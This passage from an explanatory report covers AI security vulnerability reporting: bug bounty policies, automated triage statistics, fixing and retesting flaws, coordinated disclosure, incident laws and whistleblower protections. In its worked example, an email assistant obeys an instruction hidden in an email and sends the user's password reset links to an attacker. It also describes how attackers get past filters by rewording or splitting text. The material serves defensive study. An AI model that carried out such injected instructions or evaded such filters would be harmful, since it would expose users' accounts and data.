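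Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its bounty payments but still accepts reports and credits reporters by name. Reporters must verify their findings by hand and provide screenshots (Heise's *Due to AI*). Suspending payments removes the financial reason to send junk, but also the financial reason to spend two weeks on a difficult flaw, so Nextcloud may lose some of its best reports. Intel also suspended its bounty. According to Tom's Hardware, experts suspect AI-generated reports were the cause, but Intel has not confirmed this.

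GitHub kept paying and split its researchers between a public program and a permanent private one. Under rules that GitHub (2026) applied to reports from July 27, researchers can join the private program after one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Members get faster replies and higher rewards, with at least $30,000 for a critical flaw compared with $10,000 in the public program. Both programs require a working demonstration. GitHub allows AI tools as long as a person has checked the result, which seems right, since a correct report is just as useful whether or not a model helped to find the flaw.

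### A worked example of automatic closure

Platforms have also started using AI to close reports. Lee writes that HackerOne's agents now handle close to 50% of its reports, mainly spam, duplicates and other clear-cut cases. HackenProof, the crypto platform, triages 70% of its submissions without a person and aims to reach 85% by the end of 2026. At 6,100 reports a month, 70% would be about 4,270.

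In a hypothetical example, a company receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are valid. Its filter closes 90% of the invalid reports (855) and mistakenly closes 4% of the valid ones (2).

| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Closed by the filter | 2 | 855 | 857 |
| Left for people to read | 48 | 95 | 143 |

If each report takes 15 minutes to read, the filter reduces the work from 250 hours to about 36. Valid reports rise from 5% of the queue to about 34%, so the staff are less likely to get tired and dismiss a good one. This helps an overwhelmed team a great deal, but the filter also rejects reports of two real flaws that nobody at the company knows about. Both may be trivial, or one may be the most serious of the fifty.

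Overall accuracy is as misleading for this filter as for the automated judges of jailbreaks. The filter classifies 90.3% of the reports correctly, but one that closed every report would classify 95% correctly. Lee says that HackerOne's agents match or beat the accuracy of its human analysts on the simpler verdicts. HackerOne measured this itself, and Lee does not say how many valid reports the agents closed, which customers should ask about.

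The number of lost flaws also depends on how many reports are valid. If 250 of the 1,000 reports were valid, close to HackerOne's 25%, the same filter would lose ten real flaws instead of two. A company with a good pool of researchers would therefore lose more real flaws to automatic closure and have fewer invalid reports to remove.

### Finding the mistakes

A person can check the filter by reading a random sample of the closed reports, but the sample must be large to catch rare mistakes. In the example, two of the 857 closed reports are valid, so a sample of 100 has about a 22% chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, the company would need to read about 665 reports, and the filter would then save little work.

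If a reviewer reads 100 of the 857 filtered-out reports and finds none valid, the 857 could still plausibly include as many as 24 valid reports. Since 48 valid reports got through, the filter would then have lost a third of all valid reports. Random samples can show that a filter has become much worse, but they are a bad way to find particular lost reports.

Reviewers would do better to choose most of the sample by how much harm a mistake could do. A person could read every closed report that claims critical severity and includes a working demonstration, since there should be few of these. The reviewer should also compare each report marked as a duplicate with the earlier report, because two attacks that look alike may depend on different faults, and a fix for one may not stop the other.

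Companies can also run the filter on old reports that they know were valid. In a test on 500 such reports, a filter that wrongly closes 4% would close about 20, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.6% to 6.1%. This directly measures the most important error, closing valid reports, and takes almost no staff time. But old reports may not resemble new ones, so a test that uses only web bugs from 2024 would show little about how the filter handles a prompt injection from 2026.

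Appeals can reveal mistakes that samples miss, because researchers know which of their reports they believe in. On HackerOne, commenting on an automatically closed report sends it back to a person, and the company can reopen it. Persistence can matter: OpenAI first closed the medical data report as not reproducible, then later rewarded it. But appeals depend on the researcher, and someone who is new to bounties or writes poor English may accept the first rejection.

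Appeals also create work. In the example, if senders appealed 10% of the invalid reports that were closed, staff would have about 86 reports to read in addition to the 143. Somebody using an agent to submit reports could also have it appeal every rejection, and staff would then have to read all of those reports. A sensible rule would allow one appeal per report and require the researcher to respond to the stated reason for closing it. That only works if the company gives a specific reason, because an honest researcher can't respond to "Not applicable".

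### Identity checks, track records and fees

Other measures are meant to stop bad reports before they arrive. Since the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne has required researchers to verify their identity before they submit to a bounty program. This makes it harder for someone with a poor record to start again under a new name, but it doesn't improve a researcher's first report.

Some researchers have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employer that forbids outside testing or a government that punishes it. HackerOne leaves unpaid disclosure programs open to everyone, so these researchers can still report flaws there without a reward. But Anthropic no longer takes new reports through its unpaid program, so unless it accepts reports of software flaws through another route, the identity check may now keep out even people who don't want a reward.

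Track records are another common filter. HackerOne calculates a "Signal" score from the outcomes of a researcher's earlier reports, and Node.js requires a Signal of at least 1.0. Newcomers have no score and can't earn one without submitting a report. GitHub also set a Signal requirement for its public program, but HackerOne allows people below the threshold up to four initial submissions. This seems a fair compromise, particularly with identity checks. Without them, one person could open a hundred accounts and send 400 reports. Node.js is stricter. Since February 19, 2026, newcomers without a score have had to contact its security team through the chat service Slack instead of reporting through HackerOne, and some will give up.

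The harshest measure comes from the crypto industry. In October 2026 the developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana blockchain, began requiring researchers to destroy one SOL, Solana's currency, for each report they want considered for a bounty. Researchers lose the SOL even if the report turns out to be a duplicate.

A fee like this should work well against spam. Suppose it costs $50 to submit a report and the reward is $1,000. A spammer who wins once in 100 reports earns an average of $10 per report and so loses $40 on each. An honest newcomer with a carefully tested flaw might have a 40% chance of being paid, because someone else may have reported it first or the company may decide it is out of scope. The newcomer still comes out ahead on average, but will usually lose the $50. A student in a country with low wages may not be able to risk that, though an established researcher can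 absorb a few losses.

This is especially unfair to researchers who submit duplicates, because they normally can't see a company's private reports and so can't tell whether someone has already reported the flaw. Immunefi has introduced a tool that can flag duplicates before submission, which would remove much of the risk if it is accurate. However, a tool that describes the matching report too precisely could reveal an unfixed flaw to anyone who makes a few guesses.

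A refundable deposit would treat newcomers better than a fee. The company would return it for any report that shows a genuine attempt, including duplicates and honest mistakes, and take it only for obvious junk. Forfeited deposits should go to someone other than the company, which would otherwise profit from rejecting reports. Firedancer's rule at least avoids that problem, since nobody gets the destroyed currency.

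## Fixing the flaw, retesting it and informing others

Suppose a company sells an assistant that can read a customer's email, search their files and send messages. A researcher reports that an attacker can hide an instruction in an ordinary email. When the customer asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant follows the instruction, searches the mailbox for password reset links and sends them to the attacker. The attack worked in 14 of the researcher's 20 attempts and 11 of the 20 made by the company's engineers, who rated the flaw high severity.

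A proper repair could take weeks, so the company might first switch off the assistant's ability to send email. It should also check its logs for signs that anyone other than the researcher has used the attack, because that affects whom it has to tell and how quickly.

### Finding the cause and the variants

The attack works because of four features of the product:

- The assistant gives the model the text of emails from strangers.
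- The model may treat a sentence in an email as an instruction.
- The assistant can search the whole mailbox while it writes a summary.
- The assistant can send a message to any address without asking.

Engineers can check whether each feature is necessary for the attack by changing one at a time and replaying the attack. The most obvious cause, that the model followed planted text, is also the hardest to remove. The permissions to search and send are ordinary design decisions that engineers can change in code.

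They should then look for other ways to carry out the same attack. Planted text could also arrive in a calendar invitation, an attachment, a shared document or a web page. Data could also leave through an invitation to an outsider, a shared file, a link that the customer clicks, or the address of an image that the software fetches automatically, as in EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot. Including email, there are five ways in and five ways out, or 25 combinations, and the researcher demonstrated one. If the company restricts only outgoing email, 20 combinations may still work.

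### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What it does | What it leaves open | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Prevents searches and outgoing messages during a summary | Planted text can still make the summary false | "Summarize this and send it to my boss" becomes two requests |
| Confirmation step | Asks the customer before a message leaves | Customers may approve without reading | Extra clicks and interruptions |
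| Input filter | Removes emails that look like attacks | Attacks that the filter doesn't recognize | Some harmless emails go missing from summaries |
| Output filter | Blocks messages that contain reset links or other secrets | Secrets in a disguised form, such as a code | Some legitimate messages don't go out |
| Retraining | Makes the model less likely to follow planted text | Attacks that still work some of the time | The model may also ignore instructions the customer wanted it to follow |

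Narrowing the model's permissions is usually the best first fix because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The software around the model has to enforce the limit. If the company only adds "never send email during a summary" to the model's hidden instructions, an attacker can try to override that instruction like any other.

A confirmation step is useful when the assistant needs to send messages. Ordinary software should generate the confirmation window and show the real recipient and the full message, because planted text could make the model describe a theft as a routine reply. Customers stop reading windows they see constantly. Someone who sends 40 messages a week through the assistant, two of them to new addresses, would see 40 windows if the company asked about every message, but only two if it asked about new addresses. Asking only about new addresses is probably safer for most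 people, although it wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over an existing contact's account.

Filters are quick to deploy, but even an accurate one can inconvenience many people. Suppose the assistant reads a million emails a day, of which 100 contain attacks. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless emails would block 90 attacks and about 5,000 harmless emails. About 98% of the blocked emails would be harmless, and customers might miss something important.

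Retraining is slower and more expensive, and it can change the model's behavior on unrelated tasks. Its main advantage is that it might make every product that uses the model less vulnerable to attacks that nobody at the company has thought of.

In this example, the company should stop the assistant from searching the mailbox or contacting outside addresses while it writes a summary. In other tasks, the company should require confirmation before the assistant shares anything with a new recipient. That rule should cover invitations, shared files and automatically loaded images as well as email. A filter and later retraining are also worth adding, but relying on either alone would be unwise.

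### Why blocking the submitted text is not enough

Blocking the exact text in the researcher's report would stop the original attack immediately, but not other versions of it. The block is easy to add and harms almost no legitimate users, but an attacker could get past it by translating the instruction into Portuguese, splitting it between the subject line and the body, or putting it in a picture. The model may still follow the instruction because its meaning hasn't changed, and the assistant still has permission to send the reset links.

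A filter that uses a model to recognize attacks should catch many of these changes, but an attacker can open an account and test different wordings on it before contacting a victim. If one rewording in 100 gets past the filter, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, which they can then send to thousands of people. The company could make this harder by limiting suspicious accounts, but an attacker can open more than one.

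If engineers fix the flaw by filtering out the specific text a researcher submitted, the retest is also misleading. They repeat the researcher's attack, see it fail every time and close the report, even though they have tested only whether the filter recognizes the text they gave it.

### Designing the retest

A useful retest has five parts.

| Part | What to test | What a bad result would suggest |
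|---|---|---|
| Original case | The researcher's exact input, accounts and settings | The repair doesn't work or hasn't reached this product |
| Hidden variants | New wordings, languages, ways in and ways out that the repair team hasn't seen | The repair is too narrow |
| Other versions and products | The website, phone app, programming interface and older business versions | The company repaired only one copy |
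| Ordinary tasks | Summaries, searches and messages that customers legitimately request | The repair has caused new errors |
| Next model update | All of the above, before release | The update has undone the repair |

The original case needs relatively few attempts here because the attack used to work so often. If it still succeeded 55% of the time, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about 0.03%. Testers should again check the outgoing messages as well as the assistant's replies.

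Someone outside the repair team should write the hidden variants, because a team that can see them may adjust a filter until it blocks those cases without fixing the broader problem. The tester should know how the repair works, since a determined attacker will probably figure it out. When a variant succeeds, the engineers need to see its text to find out why, so it is no longer hidden and the tester should replace it with a new one for the next round.

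Suppose the tester tries 30 variants ten times each and none succeeds. By the rule of three, 300 failures suggest a success rate below about 1%, but ten attempts with the same wording are not ten independent tests of the repair. Counting each variant once gives a more cautious limit of about 10%. The tester would therefore learn more by adding variants than by repeating the same ones, but can't infer much from either limit about a kind of attack they didn't think of.

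Testers can check a permission limit more directly, without having to fool the model first. They can make the assistant's software request an outgoing message during a summary and see whether the system refuses. If the refusal doesn't depend on the wording of the request, it is better evidence than hundreds of failed prompts.

The company should run the same set of ordinary tasks on the old and repaired versions. Suppose the old version completes 188 of 200 tasks and the repaired one completes 176. Some of the difference could be due to the model's randomness, so the testers should look at the tasks whose results changed. If 16 succeeded only before the repair and four succeeded only after it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time if the repair had no effect on reliability. The repair has probably broken something, and the testers can look for the cause in the 16 tasks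 that now fail.

The company should keep all these cases and rerun them before each model update, because an earlier retest is weak evidence about a product that has since changed. A new model may follow planted text more readily, and a new feature may add another way for data to leak.

### Fixed, mitigated or accepted

After the retest, the company has to record what happened to the flaw. Three closure states cover most cases:

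- **Fixed** means that the company removed the condition that made the attack possible, and the retest supports this.
- **Mitigated** means that the attack is rarer or less harmful, but the underlying weakness remains.
- **Accepted risk** means that the company knows about the remaining weakness and has decided not to reduce it further for now.

One report may need more than one of these labels. If the assistant can no longer send data out during a summary, the company can reasonably mark that route as fixed, but the model's tendency to follow planted text is at best mitigated. An attacker might still get the assistant to leave a bank's warning out of the summary, and the company might accept that risk because the customer can read the original email.

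An accepted risk should have a named owner, a reason and a review date. Otherwise it is hard to distinguish from a forgotten report. The company should also tell business customers about the risk, since a hospital may be less willing to accept it than a small shop.

Public status labels often don't show these differences. Uzonyi's report of leaked medical data ended with the status "Resolved", which leaves unclear whether OpenAI removed the fault or only made it less likely to recur. If OpenAI is right that prompt injection may never be fully solved, companies should close many reports of it as "Mitigated". Researchers would then know that a new variant is worth reporting, and customers would know not to give an AI assistant more access than it needs.

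### When one flaw affects several developers

If the company in the example bought access to its model from a larger developer, that developer's other customers could have the same weakness in their products. The fault might also be in an email connector that other companies also use. Even companies with separate models use similar training methods, and an attack on one model often works on others. Longpre and colleagues add that flaws could spread when a developer adapts an existing model or reuses training data.

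The companies may need to make different repairs. The model's developer could retrain it, the connector's maker could restrict recipients, and the assistant's seller could add a confirmation step. If one company publishes its repair before the others know about the attack, attackers may learn from it what to try on products that are still vulnerable.

Researchers who report a flaw to one AI company can't count on it to warn the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw, so the researcher may have to notify each company separately. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling out the forms for a dozen organizations could take a day or more, and few people will do that for a flaw that only one company might pay for.

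### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues described in June 2026, is meant to replace that work with one report. To design it, they compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organizations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One of these was a form for reporting vulnerabilities to Anthropic. They examined it in 2025, before the company closed its unpaid program. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had the fewest required fields, with four, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) form had the most, with 18 to 20 depending on earlier answers.

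Nine of the 12 had some route to public disclosure, and eight had processes for sharing reports with other organizations. But only two, run by Google and the CERT Coordination Center, asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or planned to. The omission is surprising because a company has much less time to fix a flaw if the details will soon be public.

Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academics. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail, so FLARE-AI shows optional questions only when they are relevant.

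The form has eight steps and begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the form stops and directs them to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing or sending the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine whether the form treats the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The researcher in the email example would answer no, yes and no, and would then see questions about vulnerabilities, such as what access an attacker needs.

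In the second step, the reporter names the affected system and, optionally, gives contact details. Later steps cover the flaw's effects, the evidence and any plans to publish. The form also shows relevant company policies for the selected system. In the last step, it suggests recipients. For the email attack, these could include the maker of the assistant, the developer of the model and the CERT Coordination Center. The reporter can change the list, or download the report and send it without FLARE-AI's help.

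The report comes in a structured format that other organizations' software can read, and FLARE-AI can convert it to the formats some of them already use. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports on its own servers. This is sensible because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

The design seems sound, but nobody has yet shown that it improves reporting. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws, which helped the designers clarify confusing terms and add missing options. These sessions didn't measure whether people reported more flaws or companies fixed them sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave the effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future work. They also consulted mainly North American and European organizations.

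Routing is also unfinished. When Zhu and colleagues released the demonstration version on July 1, 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. If it reaches dozens, it could make the large volume of poor AI-assisted reports harder to handle, since one bad submission would take up the time of many teams. Some of the researchers consulted suggested detecting reports that are similar in meaning, which would help with duplicates but not with poor reports that don't resemble earlier ones.

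### Coordinators and CVE identifiers

The CERT Coordination Center is a more established option for a flaw that affects several companies. It accepts reports about any vendor's products, lets reporters stay anonymous and can help researchers and vendors agree on when to publish. Its form has 13 required fields, more than three times as many as OpenAI's, but one report to the center could spare the researcher from negotiating with each company alone. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less likely than software security experts to know about such coordinators.

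A coordinator can't force a company to fix a flaw. It also needs to know which companies to contact, which is hard when vendors don't reveal whose model they use. Researchers should list every product they tested, including those on which the attack failed.

Companies can refer to a shared flaw more easily if it has a CVE identifier, a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalog. CVE Numbering Authorities can issue identifiers for vulnerabilities within their scope, and MITRE handles disputes. An AI flaw is most likely to get one if the authority can name the affected product and describe how an attacker breaks its security. The assistant's ability to send private data to strangers should fit that description. A model's general tendency to follow planted text fits less well, because no clear line separates a vulnerable model from a repaired one.

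A flaw in an online product can get an identifier too. EchoLeak received CVE-2025-32711, even though Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. Longpre and colleagues count only two CVEs related to machine learning, citing entries from 2020 and 2023, so their count is either out of date or excludes flaws in products built on models. Whether a flaw has an identifier also doesn't show how serious it is.

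AI developers now find flaws in other companies' software as well as receiving reports about their own. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review each finding from an automated system before OpenAI sends it to the software's maker. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews it. Reports normally explain the impact, the affected versions and how to reproduce the problem. The review should spare volunteer maintainers some poor reports, though the policy doesn't specify how long a reviewer should spend on each finding.

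OpenAI keeps these reports private at first and usually publishes only with the maker's consent. It sets no fixed deadline, but it may publish without consent in several situations, for example if attackers are already using the flaw or the maker hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence". By contrast, OpenAI's bounty rules require researchers who report flaws to it to wait for permission before publishing. OpenAI has good reasons to want an exception for unresponsive companies, and those reasons also apply to outside researchers.

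The policy covers flaws that OpenAI discovers, so it doesn't clearly apply when an outsider reports an attack on ChatGPT that also works on a competitor's assistant. OpenAI could close this gap by committing to share such reports with the competitor if the researcher agrees.

### What the law requires in late 2026

A company may also have to notify a government, and the deadlines can pass long before it has fixed the flaw. The main notification duties come from California's SB 53, the code that supports the EU AI Act, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

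| Rules | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
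| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |

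SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation against large developers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definition of a critical safety incident, in the copy of the law published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

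- unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from certain dangerous uses or behaviors of a model
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

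The email attack would almost certainly not qualify, even if someone used it to read thousands of people's messages. The theft of a leading model's weights wouldn't qualify under the first category either, unless someone was hurt. This is strange for a law about catastrophic risk, because the theft may be the last chance for a warning to help.

Developers send their 15-day reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and their 24-hour warnings to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's annual summaries, required from January 1, 2027, will contain only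 anonymous, combined information. Outsiders will therefore have little information to check whether a company reported a particular incident.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to broaden the law to require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York's similar law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

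The EU AI Act requires the providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The deadlines in the table come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among its signatories. Meta declined to sign and has to show in another way that it complies. The Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

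Signatories must send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reports must include the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures. This is closer to a proper audit than what California requires, which is a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. The theft of many customers' emails might count as a serious cybersecurity breach or a serious harm to fundamental rights, but a researcher's harmless demonstration wouldn't.

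The Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to ordinary vulnerabilities. Its reporting duties, in Article 14 of the law as adopted in 2024, apply from September 11, 2026. A manufacturer must notify a national cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, regardless of the number of victims. The Act covers software sold in the EU, including remote services that the software needs to perform its functions, so it probably covers an assistant in a phone or desktop app. It is less clear whether it covers a chatbot that people use only through a website.

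For many flaws, these laws leave the decision to the company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records OpenAI's statement that its incident plans include thresholds for escalating a problem and on-call staff. The institute found no information about a serious incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. That was before SB 53 took effect, and companies may have unpublished internal plans.

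In the email example, the company's duties depend largely on what the logs show. If they show only the researcher's tests on their own accounts, the company probably doesn't have to notify anyone under these three laws. If they show that an attacker stole a customer's reset links, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the product, the company must send the first warning within 24 hours of learning of the theft. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. Privacy laws may require further notices. The company can't wait for the retest before doing any of this, and customers with stolen reset links need to secure their accounts immediately.

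## Whistleblower channels and the laws that protect their users

Incident-reporting laws rely on companies to tell governments about their own failures. If a company stays silent, an employee may be the only person who can report the failure. Whether they can do so safely depends mostly on whom they tell and how the law treats the problem they found. The law has large gaps in its protection for employees who report weak security.

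### Seven places to take a concern

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in California thinks that too many people have access to its sensitive systems. The table compares the people the engineer could tell. "Usual protection" means that the law protects people who report suspected violations of law, and some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers.

| Route | Who learns the engineer's name | Who can demand evidence | Protection in California |
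|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager and anyone the manager tells | Only the company | Usual protection |
| Security team | The staff who handle the report | Only the company | Usual protection, if the recipient has authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| Internal hotline | Possibly nobody | Only the company | Usual protection |
| Board | The directors and whoever prepares their papers | The board, from management | Probably the usual protection |
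| Regulator | Agency staff, unless the report is anonymous | The agency, within its legal powers | Usual protection, if the engineer picks the right agency |
| Lawmaker | The lawmaker's office | A committee with subpoena power | Uncertain outside an official inquiry |
| Press | The journalist and often an editor | Nobody | No explicit protection |

Internal routes are usually the quickest way to get a flaw fixed, but they can be risky for the employee. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI employees and campaigns for better reporting channels, cites research by Kohn and colleagues that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). Most employees probably tell a manager first, so the figure doesn't show that telling a manager is more dangerous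 than telling a regulator. For example, if 95% of whistleblowers reported internally and made up 90% of the retaliation cases, they would be about half as likely to suffer retaliation as those who reported externally.

A hotline can hide an engineer's name, but the content of the report may reveal it. If the report quotes an access log that only six people have seen, the company can narrow the author down to those six. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that California does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report. Anonymity also makes a report harder to audit unless the hotline lets investigators send the author questions.

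The board is a good place to take a complaint about managers because it can order them to produce records, but going to the board can also be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had taken security concerns to its board, and he and the company disagree about whether that contributed to his dismissal.

A regulator can often demand documents that the engineer was not allowed to copy, but only within its legal powers. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken a law. The state's AI whistleblower provisions also don't require outside agencies to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, so the engineer should ask whether the agency will do so before giving a name.

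Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but a single member normally can't. California's AI law protects disclosures to a "federal authority", which LawAI thinks may not include members of Congress. The state's general whistleblower law protects people who give information to a public body conducting an inquiry, so an engineer would be safer answering a committee's questions than sending a lawmaker an unsolicited file.

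Journalists can't compel anyone to give them evidence, but a published story may lead someone with that power to use it. LawAI notes that California's AI law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.

### Which employees and dangers SB 53 covers

SB 53 builds on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. Under that section, employees may report anything they have reasonable cause to believe violates a state or federal law or regulation, even if they turn out to be wrong. They can tell a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

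This was of limited use to AI staff when few laws covered AI security. SB 53 gave the largest developers new duties, and every California employee can now report a breach of them. Kodama and Chen explain that a large developer must publish a framework that includes how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and can be fined for not following that framework. If a framework stated that only 20 people could access the weights and the company gave access to 200, an employee who reported this would be reporting a violation of law.

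Fewer people are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 protects such reports only when they come from a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI says this could include anyone responsible for information security, or only members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

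Security engineers have a decent argument that they are covered employees. The Labor Code's whistleblower rules count unauthorized access to model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes death, injury or loss of property, whereas the rules on companies' own reports count it only if it causes death or injury. A security engineer might therefore be covered because their job is to prevent a theft that the company would not have to report.

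Covered employees must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage applies to a single incident, in which the model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
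- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A foreseeable danger of 40 deaths falls below the threshold. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths might qualify, but that depends on whether 1% is a "material" risk, and SB 53 doesn't specify a probability. LawAI adds that the law excludes cyberattacks that a person directs, however large. An engineer worried about criminals using a stolen model to attack hospitals might therefore have to show that the model would act largely on its own.

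The protections also leave out contractors, whom AI companies often use to test their models. A California Legislature analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. LawAI suggests that some full-time contractors could argue in court that they are really employees.

It isn't always clear which companies the law covers. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have used enough computing power to be covered, and only OpenAI as a large developer. Employees of other companies may need to know how much computing power went into a model to tell which rights they have.

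### The anonymous process and claims of retaliation

Large developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 anonymously inside the company. According to the text published by FindLaw, the company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing.

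These duties could be as valuable as the protection from retaliation. They should produce a dated record of what the company knew, so directors who received a warning would find it hard to deny it later. An employee who receives three monthly updates with no sign of progress also has a good reason to go to a regulator.

LawAI found that SB 53 could leave an honest employee unprotected. Employees need only a good-faith belief that something is wrong to use the anonymous process, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. An engineer who sincerely misreads a log may therefore use the process properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company discovers who sent the report and retaliates.

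Suppose the company dismisses the engineer a month after a protected report. In court, the engineer must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees a great deal, because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives.

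A judge can also order temporary relief before the case ends if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and must consider whether the company's conduct would make other employees afraid to speak up. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is no more than 0.002% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the possibility of a lawsuit is a much better deterrent.

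### Europe and New York

Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, and covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. The feedback must describe what the company has done or plans to do, so the fix itself can come later.

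People can also report directly to an authority, which normally has the same deadlines but may take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases. The Directive restricts who may learn a reporter's identity without their consent. Unlike SB 53, it explicitly protects some public disclosures, for example when an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger.

The European AI Office is the authority for the most capable general-purpose models, and it can require developers to provide documents. Whistleblowers can report to it anonymously through an online tool. Kodama and Chen write that the Directive's protections for AI Act reports became enforceable in August 2026 for employees whose contracts are governed by EU law. An engineer on a California contract can send the office a report, but probably couldn't use the Directive to sue if fired for it.

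Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have made a broader promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives competent authorities work-related information about systemic risks, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe it. This seems to include staff outside Europe. However, the commitment is between the company and the European Commission, so an employee would find it harder to enforce than a right of their own.

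New York's RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to SB 53, seems to add no separate protections for workers. It will help them mainly by giving AI companies new duties, because the state's general whistleblower law already protects people who report violations. That law also protects contractors and covers reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety. LawAI notes that a danger to one person can be enough, so New York workers may be better protected than Californians when they report a serious hazard that falls short of a catastrophe.

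### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, who questioned OpenAI about its agreements in 2024, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. The Senate sent the bill, S.1792, to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to Congress's official record, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. The bill was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

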